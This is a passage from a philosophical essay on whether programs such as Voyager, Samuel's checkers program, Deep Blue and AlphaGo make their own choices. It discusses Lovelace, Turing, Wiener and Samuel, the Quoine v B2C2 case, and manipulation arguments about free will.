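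This argument has an obvious appeal. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the character has a furnace, a piece of coal and four pieces of raw iron. Someone who knows that Voyager is trying to make new things can guess that it will smelt the iron. Wang and colleagues also published Voyager's control loop as about a page of pseudocode, a simplified outline of a program. A reader can predict from this outline that Voyager will give up on a task after four rounds, but not which task it will attempt next. That depends on GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues could use only by sending it text and reading its replies.

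However, "the only viable one" is too strong. If Voyager drops a task after four failures, the best explanation is that its loop allows only four attempts, not that it lost interest. The design stance explains why Voyager stops, while the intentional stance explains why it is smelting iron.

### Does Voyager meet the conditions?

GPT-4 proposes Voyager's individual tasks, but Wang and colleagues set the overall goal, instructing it to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide variety of tasks and become the world's best Minecraft player. They also required each task to be new, interesting and not too hard, and forbade proposals to build a shelter, even at night. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up project, says that the instructions focus on collecting the game's resources, from wood to diamond.

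Martela says that agents like Voyager create goals for themselves, but Voyager creates only its tasks, not its overall goal. It can still satisfy List's first condition, which doesn't say where a goal must come from.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues provides some good evidence for causal control, although they were testing something else. They put Voyager, with no possessions, in a new Minecraft world and gave it one of four unfamiliar tasks: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword or a compass, or filling a bucket with lava. It completed each task in all three attempts. Voyager's actions changed with the task, as List's first counterfactual requires, and it achieved the same result in every attempt at a given task, which supports the second.

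These experiments show that Voyager's current task controls what it does, but not that stable beliefs and desires control which task it proposes. List mentions the worry that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, so that its output doesn't reflect any settled state. He thinks that whether such models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, since an accurate internal picture of the world could help a model predict text. One could test this in Voyager by rewording the curriculum's instructions without changing their meaning. If Voyager then proposed very different tasks in the same situation, the wording would explain its behavior better than any belief about what to do next.

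The condition about alternatives is harder to judge. The curriculum prompts GPT-4 to reason about the player's progress and then propose exactly one task. GPT-4 may internally compare the results of several tasks, but nothing in Voyager's design requires it to. This would count against Voyager on McCarthy's account, but not necessarily on List's, because List allows an agent's evaluation of its options to be fast and instinctive.

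The verdicts on the two programs are odd when compared. List withholds free will from the chess computer, even though it explicitly compares its options, perhaps millions of them. Voyager might propose its next task without comparing anything, yet Martela grants it free will by List's own conditions. He does so because Voyager's behavior is varied and we can explain much of it by supposing that the program has goals. These may be reasonable criteria, but they are different from how far a program compares courses of action before it takes one.

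Another objection is that a language model does nothing until somebody prompts it. List answers that an agent can be dormant at times, like a hibernating animal, and still make choices while it is active. Voyager's control loop sends the next prompt automatically, so the program can continue indefinitely without a person. The objection applies better to a chatbot, but even there, the need for a prompt affects when the chatbot acts, not whether it makes choices when it does.

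### Would the choice disappear if we understood the program?

If a program makes choices whenever an observer needs to describe it that way, then whether a chess engine makes choices depends on who is observing it. An engineer with a fast enough computer could predict the engine's every move by running a copy, so she wouldn't need to treat it as a player. Her neighbor, who has only a chessboard, would need to. The engine would therefore make choices when it played the neighbor but not when it played the engineer. If the neighbor then bought a fast enough computer, the engine would lose its free will even though nothing about it had changed.

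This is a serious objection to making free will depend on our need for an explanation. Martela's definition seems especially vulnerable to it, because he asks what an observer must assume. In an interview with ZME Science, *Does AI have free will?*, he defends judging systems from the outside, arguing that we can never really observe anything from the inside. He may be right about experience, but the experiments on Leela show that researchers can look inside a network and learn a good deal about how it selects moves.

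List suggests a better answer, which is that the usefulness of explaining a system as an agent can be evidence that it is one, but isn't what makes it one. A driving license is evidence that someone can drive, but losing the license doesn't take away the ability. Likewise, physicists have reason to believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity would still exist if nobody needed the explanation. On this view, the engine doesn't stop choosing when the engineer finds another way to predict its moves.

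The reply works, but it limits what List can conclude. If explanatory usefulness is only evidence of choice, then being able to describe a chess computer as a function from positions to positions doesn't show that the computer makes no choices, just as lacking a license doesn't show that someone drives badly. At most, we have one less reason to think it makes choices. We may have other reasons, most obviously that we can read its code and see that it compares moves.

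Understanding a program better can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for saying that it makes choices. If we inspect McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs and find that one only looks up its moves, we have good grounds to say that it wasn't choosing. Inspecting the other confirms our suspicion that it compares its moves. Similarly, when researchers found that Leela's network represents a later move and uses it to select an earlier one, it became more reasonable to describe the network as looking ahead.

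McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, gives further reasons for describing a program in terms of beliefs and desires even when we have its complete listing. We may know the code but be unable to observe the program's present state. Simulating it may be a billion times too slow. From a short description of its beliefs, we may also learn something that no finite number of simulations could show, such as that it will not give up its queen unless it expects something in return. Programmers can often find a fault by first identifying a false belief and then looking at the details that produced it.

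McCarthy concedes that these reasons all come from limits on what we can find out and calculate. He says mental descriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for people. The objector can take this as an admission that an unlimited observer, such as McCarthy's superhuman Martians, would have no use for the concept of choice.

But a description can be true even if it isn't needed. A Martian can predict from the electronics that the program will play B. If it also wants to know what would have changed the move, it will find that a different score for A could have, but moving the photographs could not. The counterfactuals in List's definition of causal control were true before the Martian arrived. The Martian may express them in terms of voltages, but they are still facts about the program, not about anyone's ignorance.

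McCarthy gives a related example in which a ski instructor says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Another instructor blames the way the student placed his weight. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which the position of the knees can vary while the rest stays the same. A complete physical description of the slope and the skier wouldn't separate the knees from everything else in this way. McCarthy thinks that a useful concept like deliberate action may similarly seem to vanish if we try to define it in terms of complete states of the world. He proposes calling a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different, which makes sense within an approximate theory that includes intentions.

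An incompatibilist will object that the approximate theory leaves out the detail that determines the move. But this is the old objection from determinism, and it applies however much we know about the program. The thermostat is a bigger problem for this defense. It would have switched off if its state for "too cold" had been absent, and that doesn't depend on what we know either. McCarthy readily says that thermostats have beliefs. To avoid saying that they also make choices, we need a condition beyond the right counterfactuals. McCarthy's own seems the best candidate. It requires the system to work out what several actions would lead to before it takes one. A chess program does this however well we understand it, unlike a thermostat.

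## Does a program only carry out its designers' will?

A chess program may work out what several moves would lead to before it plays one, but people wrote the instructions for doing so. The program's choices may therefore seem to be theirs. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made the best-known remark of this kind in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

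People often take Lovelace to have claimed more than she did. In the same notes, she points out that nobody has to work out a formula before giving it to the engine, because knowing the series of operations is enough. She also imagines making up mathematical laws and running the engine to get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected little practical use from this. She therefore thought people had to know the procedure, not the answer. Similarly, a programmer who knows minimax can order a computer to find a move that the programmer could never have found alone.

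### Turing's replies

In his 1950 paper, Turing considers several possible meanings of "Lady Lovelace's objection", including that a machine can never do anything really new. He asks who can be certain that their own original work didn't just grow from a seed planted by teaching. This doesn't show that machines are original, but the objector now needs a standard of originality that people meet and machines don't. The standard can't be having received nothing from anyone else, since no person would meet it.

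The objection might also mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing says that machines often surprise him, largely because he calculates too hastily what they will do. He expects a critic to answer that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind and is no credit to the machine. He replies that the same is true when a person or a book surprises him. He thinks the objection rests on the mistaken assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

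A program's ability to surprise its designers doesn't prove much about whether it only carries out their will, since a leaking roof can also surprise its builder. Turing made a better argument, based on learning. He proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it, although he might still be able to predict some of its behavior. Turing thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

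Lovelace could have replied that we would know how to order the machine to learn. That is true, but ordering it to learn doesn't tell it which moves to make, just as a music teacher who tells a pupil to practice improvising hasn't told her which notes to play.

### How Samuel's program learned

By 1955, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that learned. It chose moves by look-ahead and minimax, scoring positions with a weighted sum like Shannon's (*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, 1959). In the more ambitious of two versions, the program adjusted the weights as it played.

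Samuel gave it a list of 38 features of a position that might matter, such as how freely each side could move. The program used 16 of them at a time and learned their weights as follows:

1. It scored the position on the board and stored the result.
2. At its next turn, it scored the new position by looking ahead and subtracted the stored score. Samuel called the difference delta.
3. A positive delta suggested that the earlier position had been better than its score. Features that had counted in the program's favor therefore deserved more weight, and features that had counted against it deserved less. A negative delta suggested the opposite.
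4. For each feature, the program kept a running average, C, of how well the feature's sign had agreed with delta's. It updated the average by adding (s − C)/N, where s is 1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they didn't. N was 16 at first and rose to 256 with experience, so that later moves changed the average less.
5. It set the weights from these averages.

Suppose that a feature has an average of 0.20 and its sign agrees with delta's. With N at 16, the average rises by 0.80/16 to 0.25. To compare two features, the program divided the larger average by the smaller, rounded the result down to a whole number n, and gave the feature with the larger average 2ⁿ times the weight of the other. If the larger average stays at 0.60, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.4, so n falls from 3 to 2 and the weaker feature's weight rises from an eighth of the stronger one's to a quarter.

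If a feature's average became negative, the program reversed the feature's sign and began counting it as a disadvantage instead of an advantage. If a feature repeatedly had the lowest average, the program moved it back to a reserve list and replaced it with another.

Samuel used two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, which played each other. Only Alpha changed its weights during a game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost a few times, usually three, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, in case the learning had reached a dead end.

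In the first 28 games, Alpha discarded 29 features. It played terribly at first, but by the end people described its play as better than average. After 13 or 14 games in a second series, many features turned out to have started with the wrong sign. Samuel concluded that with 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to beat its programmer.

Samuel's program beat him without mastering checkers, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says his work gave people the false impression that the game was solved. Even a program that isn't a champion raises the question of whose moves it is playing if it plays moves its programmer wouldn't have found.

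The program could not change the value assigned to having more pieces than its opponent. Samuel fixed this value himself and described it as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have tried to lose its pieces and could only have learned "to play a better and better give-away game".

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought Samuel's program refuted the popular version of Lovelace's remark. His May 1960 paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He wrote that checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has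 made them". The programs showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted the features of a position, although people had supplied the list of features.

Samuel could stop his program, change its weights by hand or restore an earlier version. But Wiener thought that "completely effective" control also requires understanding what a machine is doing in time to intervene. He accepted that we may eventually be able to understand any machine we build, but said that this might take years or even generations.

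Samuel's program was already too fast for anyone to follow. It usually spent about 30 seconds on a move and could evaluate up to 4,000 positions in that time.

None of this requires a machine to have a will. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. When a machine acts too quickly for us to interfere, Wiener says, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. He assumes that people put the purpose there.

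Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that hasn't been put in, except when it malfunctions. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

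It is natural to describe much of what Samuel's checkers program did as carrying out his will. He wanted it to win, so he made it value extra pieces, and when it set a trap for an opponent's piece, the trap served his purpose. The reversed signs, where the program started out favoring a feature and then learned to avoid it, are harder to describe this way. The program was following Samuel's rule for changing signs, but he may never have had any intention, or even an opinion, about that feature.

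"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that a program's output follows from its code and all its inputs. This is true of an ordinary program, and in this sense anyone who puts in a formula for π has also put in its billionth digit. The sentence can also mean that somebody must have had the output in mind, which is false. Samuel needs only the first meaning to deny that the machine works by magic, whereas Wiener was attacking the second, so much of their disagreement was about different claims.

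Samuel also didn't supply all of the program's inputs himself. The simpler version of the program stored positions and their scores, and some of these came from games against other people, including several checkers masters. So even if all of the program's moves came from its inputs, that wouldn't mean they all came from its programmer.

Samuel held to his view as the program improved. By the time of Burck's article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), it was consistently beating him. He attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed, and insisted that it used only techniques people already knew. He expected future programs to modify their own rules, and even their ways of modifying them, but only after people had shown them how. In his 1981 comments on Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers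 of automation", and that his fears had proved largely unjustified.

### Magic or illusion

In 1960, Samuel argued that a machine could carry out people's wishes in ever more elaborate ways without acquiring a will of its own. He concluded that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's".

Samuel's reasoning seems to be that a will would have to come from somewhere. If everything in a machine comes from its program and data, a will from anywhere else would be magic. But if a program and data could produce a will, then a mechanical process could produce one, and perhaps human wills are mechanical too. Samuel assumed that this would make human wills illusions.

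A compatibilist can reject that last assumption. Digestion turned out to be a chemical process, but nobody concluded that we don't digest our food. Likewise, if deciding turned out to be a mechanical process in the brain, it would not follow that nobody decides anything. The compatibilist can therefore accept that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's, at least in that they follow from earlier causes, and still deny that the human will is an illusion.

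According to Burck, the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held something close to this view of human behavior. They argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because his genes program him at birth and his later development depends on how he uses the input he gets from life. Simon said that the "free behavior of a reasonably intelligent human" could be understood as the product of a finite set of laws. The compatibilist still has to defend the claim that such behavior is really free, which Simon's remark leaves open.

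Rejecting the dilemma shows only that being mechanical is not enough to rule out a will. The checkers program might still lack other things that a will requires, such as the ability to care about anything except winning.

Libertarians can keep Samuel's conclusion by arguing that human beings have a kind of freedom that no mechanism could have. But they need to explain where this freedom comes from. Samuel accuses his opponents of believing in magic, and believing in a will that doesn't come from a person's genes, upbringing or circumstances seems open to the same charge. Libertarians such as Kane try to answer it by appealing to indeterminism in the brain, but Samuel offers no such explanation.

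Samuel could instead argue that the important difference between programs and people is that a programmer builds a machine to serve the programmer's intentions, whereas the genes and circumstances that shape people have no intentions. This argument would be more promising because it doesn't depend on whether people are mechanical. But it is different from the dilemma, and it raises a question that needs separate treatment, which is whether a choice can be your own when someone else planned its causes.

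Samuel allowed one apparent exception. He told Burck that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them, though he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. If such a machine is possible at all, however unlikely, then something people built could become independent of them without magic. Samuel's general claim about machines must then be a claim about the machines he knew how to build.

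### Can a creator play a real game against its creature?

Wiener returned to the checkers program in his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* He compares Samuel's games against the program to God's contest with the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. If God made the Devil, and all the Devil's powers come from God, it is hard to see how their contest could be real. Wiener asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature.

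He answers that a limited creator can. An all-knowing and all-powerful God would know every reply in advance and could change any he disliked, so the contest wouldn't be a real one. Samuel had no such knowledge or power. He had given the program everything it needed to play, but he didn't know what it would do next, and he could lose.

Samuel could fall into the program's traps, which suggests that its moves were not his in the way that his own were. If they had been, he would have been playing both sides, like someone studying a game alone. Such a player knows the purpose of every move because she thought of it herself, so she can't unknowingly fall into a trap she set.

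A significant game may not require free will, though. A solitaire player can also lose to a deck she shuffled herself, because she doesn't know the order of the cards. The checkers program is a better opponent than the cards because it responds to her moves and selects its own for their effects. But Wiener's question is about whether the creator can lose a contest, not whether the creature is free.

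### Four things "the designers' will" can mean

People who say that a program only carries out its designers' will may mean that the designers set its goal, wrote its rule for choosing moves, foresaw the move it played, or intended that move. Some of these claims can be true of a move when others are false.

Foresight and intention are particularly easy to confuse. DeepMind's engineers could foresee that AlphaZero would play terribly at the start of its training, but they did not intend it. A designer can also intend a result without intending any particular way of reaching it. Samuel intended his program to find strong moves, and it found some that he had never considered.

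| Move | Set the goal? | Wrote the selection rule? | Foresaw the move? | Intended that move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A move by which Samuel's program beat him | Yes | Partly: he wrote the search, the list of features and the learning method, but the program set most of the weights | No | No, only that it should play well |
| A surprising move that Deep Blue found by search | Yes | Yes | No | No, only that it should play well |
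| Deep Blue's knight sacrifice in the last game against Kasparov | Yes | Yes, including an instruction to use stored openings | Yes, if Kasparov allowed it | Yes |
| AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol | Yes | Partly: people wrote the search and the training method, but training set the networks' numbers | No | No, only that it should play well |

Deep Blue appears twice because the answers can differ between moves by the same program. Besides its search, it had a library of openings that grandmasters had helped prepare. In the final game of the 1997 match, its eighth move, which gave up a knight for a pawn, came from this library. People had studied the position beforehand and decided what the machine should do there, so it makes good sense to say that the move carried out their will.

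Kasparov accused IBM of letting a human player intervene in the second game, because one of Deep Blue's moves seemed to him so unlike a computer's. IBM denied it. If every move Deep Blue made had already been its designers' move, Kasparov would have had little to complain about. He had agreed to play against a machine that people had built and programmed, but not against people who were choosing its moves during the game.

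That match also provides an example of Samuel's exception for malfunctions. In the first game, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had prevented the program from choosing a move, so it had fallen back on a random legal one. The engineers had written the fallback, but they neither foresaw nor intended the rook move. Crediting the move to Deep Blue's own will would be just as strange, since the program had no reason to play it.

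In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which professional players would hardly ever have done in that position. The move was not a malfunction, though some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and later the match by four games to one.

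David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, told *Wired* that the program had put the probability of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. That estimate came from a network that DeepMind had first trained to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, so it doesn't measure how likely AlphaGo was to play the move or how risky the move was. Further training through self-play and a search of the position led AlphaGo to choose the move anyway.

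The low probability that a human would play move 37 is good evidence that AlphaGo's designers didn't foresee it. The human games used to train AlphaGo pointed strongly away from the move, and the engineers were not good enough at Go to have suggested it. The probability is weaker evidence that AlphaGo was free, because a faulty program could also play moves that hardly any human would choose. Move 37 is more interesting than Deep Blue's rook move in that AlphaGo selected it because its calculations favored it.

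AlphaGo also depended less than Samuel's program on concepts that people had given it. Samuel chose all 38 features, and his program could only select and weight them, while AlphaGo's networks formed most of their standards during training. That made AlphaGo closer to the brain-like machines that Samuel had set aside in 1959 as impractical. But its engineers had fixed the goal of winning just as firmly as Samuel had, so AlphaGo could not decide that an unusual move was worth playing even if it lost the game.

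The people who built these programs therefore always set the goal and wrote all or part of the selection rule, but they usually neither foresaw nor intended the particular move. Samuel was right about the goal, and Wiener was right that the machines made many moves that nobody had put into them. The claim that a program only carries out its designers' will is wrong if it means that they chose each move.

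However, this doesn't mean the moves express the program's own will, as Deep Blue's rook move shows. If the engineers didn't choose move 37, that removes one rival explanation, but any argument that AlphaGo chose it has to rest on how AlphaGo selected the move.

A defender of Samuel might answer that the engineers intended whatever move the procedure selected, and so intended move 37. But suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her the best house he can find for a certain price, and he buys one she has never seen. She intended him to buy a house, but not that particular one. The purchase may still bind her, because the law can hold her to what her agent does within his instructions. Courts have had to decide how far similar reasoning applies when the agent is a program.

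### Whose knowledge counts in *Quoine v B2C2*?

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade there without anyone approving each transaction. The program normally based its prices on other offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, who wrote the relevant software, had also given it a fallback price for selling ether, a cryptocurrency, when it couldn't find enough offers. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether.

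In April 2017, an oversight at the exchange Quoine stopped the program that supplied many of its offers. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who were trading with borrowed money no longer had enough to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the going rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

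Quoine argued partly that the trades had been a mistake. A court may refuse to enforce a contract if one side was fundamentally mistaken and the other side knew it. But programs had made these contracts, and nobody at B2C2 had known about them at the time. The court had to decide whose knowledge mattered, and at what point in time.

In 2019, Simon Thorley, the judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, held that the programs were deterministic and had no minds of their own. He compared them to a kitchen blender that saves a cook from mixing ingredients by hand. So what mattered was what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote that part of the program. Boonen had chosen an extreme price to protect B2C2 if market data ran out. He had not expected that only people acting by mistake would accept it, so the defense failed.

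The Court of Appeal upheld this result by four to one in 2020. The majority also looked at the programmer's knowledge, but extended the relevant period beyond the writing of the program, up to the time the contract was made. They asked whether he had known, or should be treated as knowing, that anyone who accepted the offer would be mistaken, and whether he had meant to take advantage of the mistake.

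Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made little sense to look for a human state of mind at the moment of a trade when the system was meant to run without human involvement. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

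The majority's decision gives Samuel little support, because the judges were deciding when a mistake cancels a contract, and that doesn't require a theory of the will. They did treat the program as something that carried out instructions, and they looked for the relevant mental state in Boonen, who wrote those instructions. But they did not find that he had foreseen or intended those particular trades. B2C2 kept the benefit of the trades partly because he hadn't planned to exploit anybody's mistake.

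The emphasis on determinism is also less helpful than it looks. The majority's test was workable because a person had chosen the relevant rule, not because the program followed it deterministically. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin himself. Suppose instead that a neural network had learned to offer that price after millions of simulated trades. It could be just as deterministic as B2C2's program, yet its programmer might never have thought about such a price, so his knowledge would tell the court very little. Thorley had limited his ruling to programs like those in front of him and left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

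The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has since proposed rules that don't depend on the programmer in this way. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, covers both AI systems and simpler ones. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it generally attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if somebody else wrote it. An optional provision would stop one party from relying on an action that the other could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known this. That is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, although a model law isn't binding until a country adopts it. Under these rules, the user is responsible for the contract whether or not anyone chose its terms, so a court can decide who owes the money without deciding whether the program made a choice.

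## Can a program's choices be its own if others set its goals?

Nobody at DeepMind chose AlphaGo's move 37, but its engineers chose the goal that the move served. Some critics of AI think this makes the move the engineers' choice. Delarivière's *Artificial Free Will* attributes to Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores the view that a program only passes on its programmer's commitments. Dennett answers, and Delarivière agrees, that congratulating Deep Blue's designers on beating Kasparov is like congratulating Kasparov's parents and teachers on his world title. In both cases the congratulations may well be deserved, but the people receiving them didn't find the winning moves.

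This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because Kasparov's parents couldn't ensure that he would want only to win at chess, whereas Deep Blue's designers could give it that single goal. The founder of the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* similarly has its members conditioned from childhood to want only what they can have, so they all do as they please and nobody needs to force them. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna quotes Kane's verdict that the members' wills are not their own, because other people created their purposes.

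Philosophers use cases like this in manipulation arguments, which try to show that a causally determined agent is no freer than one whose choices someone else secretly arranged.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

The philosopher Derk Pereboom's version has four cases, and in each one Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. He has no irresistible urge to kill, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He can also regulate his behavior by moral reasons, and sometimes does. He therefore meets the conditions that several leading compatibilists set for acting freely.

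- Case 1: Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about what to do. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will decide to kill White as a result. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They can't control him directly afterwards.
- Case 3: Plum's family and community trained him to reason in the same way, when he was too young to prevent it.
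- Case 4: Plum is an ordinary person with an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and he is just as selfish as in the other cases.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Plum doesn't act freely in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next can explain why Plum would lack freedom in the first but have it in the second.
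3. So Plum doesn't act freely in Case 4.

Plum in Case 4 stands for anyone in a deterministic world, so Pereboom concludes that determinism rules out free will, by which he means the control someone needs to deserve blame or praise. His explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, puts all the manipulation before birth. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its complete state, so she can work out exactly which fertilized egg, or zygote, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman named Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks the matter over calmly, judges that a certain action is best and does it, as Diana had planned. The argument runs:

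1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not a free agent.
2. There is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action.

Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

### The same steps with a chess program

A similar series of cases applies to a chess program. In the two-move example, A was worth −2 and B was worth 0. Suppose an engineer adds 3 points to every position that can follow A, just before the program compares the moves. A is now worth +1, so the program plays A. In a second case, a programmer wrote the same bonus into the evaluation function before the program's first game. In a third, the program learned the bonus through self-play, using a training procedure that people designed. In a fourth,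 a disk fault created the bonus by changing a number in the program's memory.

The program still responds to threats in all four cases. If the opponent's best reply to A were worth −4 instead of −2, A would be worth −1 even with the bonus, and the program would play B. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom makes the same kind of point about Plum. He imagines that the neuroscientists add 15 units of selfishness, the least that will lead to the murder. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, the murder would have required 16, so he would have let White live.

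When the engineer adds the bonus during the game, we would naturally say that she picked A and the program didn't. If no difference between neighboring cases matters, then A isn't the program's own choice after the disk fault either. But it isn't the engineer's choice then, because she had nothing to do with the bonus. Even if the argument works, it shows only that the move isn't the program's own choice, so it can't show that AlphaGo's moves belong to DeepMind.

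If determinism is true of Kasparov, the argument also implies that his moves are not his own. Pereboom intends this result, since he doubts that people have free will in this sense. Anyone who wants to use the argument against programs alone has to find a relevant difference between people and programs.

### Running the argument backwards

McKenna accepts that nothing important changes between the four cases, but he starts from Case 4, where Plum has grown up normally. Plum can feel remorse about the murder or take pride in it, and he can resent other people or be grateful to them. Someone who is undecided about determinism isn't entitled to assume that he is free or that he isn't. If the cases are alike, she should be equally undecided about Cases 3, 2 and 1. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply because he doesn't concede that Plum is unfree, even in Case 1.

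McKenna admits that this result is modest. He also concedes that Pereboom gains something by making the hidden causes of a choice visible, and he wants both directions weighed. Pereboom says that an incompatibilist can't call people irrational for not sharing his reaction to the cases.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, gives a similar reply to Mele. In his story, John and Mary use contraception, but it fails and they have Ernie. Their wish not to have a child plainly has no bearing on whether Ernie acts freely thirty years later. Fischer then changes their intentions step by step, so that they want a child, then a particular kind of child, and finally a child who will perform one particular action at thirty. He doesn't see how any of these changes could make Ernie less free, and he thinks the same holds if Diana takes the couple's place. He calls the result a stalemate, because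 people who start with Diana's case tend to reach the opposite verdict and the argument gives no reason to start with one case rather than the other.

A programmer can do to a program in an afternoon what only a goddess like Diana could do to a person. With the toy random number generator described earlier, the program broke its first tie by choosing B when the seed was 7 and C when it was 2. An engineer who wants C can run copies with different seeds until one of them plays it, say with seed 2. Suppose another engineer types in 2 because that is her daughter's age. The two programs are then identical, and they play C by the same process. Only the first engineer intended C, but it is hard to believe that her intention makes her program less free than the other one.

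Fischer's reply is therefore convincing about the goal as well. If a copy of AlphaZero came about by accident, with no engineers behind it, its moves would be no more or less its own than AlphaZero's. But that doesn't show that either program's moves are its own. McKenna's reply is persuasive largely because Plum resembles us so closely, and a chess program has no remorse, pride or moral upbringing for a compatibilist to point to.

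### Looking for a difference

Other compatibilists give soft-line replies. They agree that the manipulated agent isn't free, but say he differs in some important way from an ordinary person whose actions are determined. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr divide these replies into those that focus on the manipulator and those that focus on how the manipulation bypassed the agent's own capacities.

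Buckareff compares the manipulator in Case 1 to a neurophysiologist in an example by Christopher Peacocke. The neurophysiologist reads what you intend to do and decides to send your muscles exactly the right impulses. Your arm moves as you intended, but whether it moves is up to him. Buckareff concludes that you haven't acted at all, and that direct manipulation likewise prevents Plum from acting. Ordinary deterministic causation involves no such intervention. If IBM had let a grandmaster intervene against Kasparov, as Kasparov suspected, Deep Blue's move would similarly have depended on another agent's decision.

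Buckareff adds that an implanted device could do the neurophysiologist's work in his absence, carrying out its designer's intentions "by proxy". AlphaGo's situation is different, although Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions derive from its programmer's sounds similar. The implanted device intervenes in someone else's action to guarantee an outcome its designer had in mind, whereas AlphaGo didn't intervene in anybody's action when it played move 37, and its engineers had no particular move in mind.

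A more general worry about this approach is that it may not matter whether there is a manipulator. Pereboom says that Plum would be no freer if the manipulation came from a machine that had formed spontaneously, without a designer. De Marco and Cyr describe a gentle woman called Natalie who sleeps through an electromagnetic storm, wakes up with the values of a murderer and kills her neighbor. If she isn't free, the reason can't be a manipulator's intentions, because there was no manipulator.

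Replies about bypassing work better for Natalie's case. De Marco and Cyr illustrate them with two of Mele's characters. Chuck enjoys killing, partly because he deliberately got rid of his early reluctance to torture animals. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until psychologists replace her values with ones like Chuck's while she is asleep. The next day she kills a neighbor, in line with her new values. Unlike Chuck, she had no part in acquiring them. The psychologists bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, which, according to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, include the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values.

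As De Marco and Cyr point out, this account can't distinguish Ernie from the rest of us, because Diana finishes her work before he has any capacities to bypass. The same is true of AlphaZero, which had the goal of winning from its first game. Suppose DeepMind had reversed that goal overnight, so that AlphaZero tried to lose. The engineers wouldn't have bypassed anything, because AlphaZero never had the capacity to assess its values or hold on to them, although from the outside the change would look a lot like what happened to Sally. On this view, the problem for AlphaZero is that it lacks the capacities that could have made the goal its own, whoever set it.

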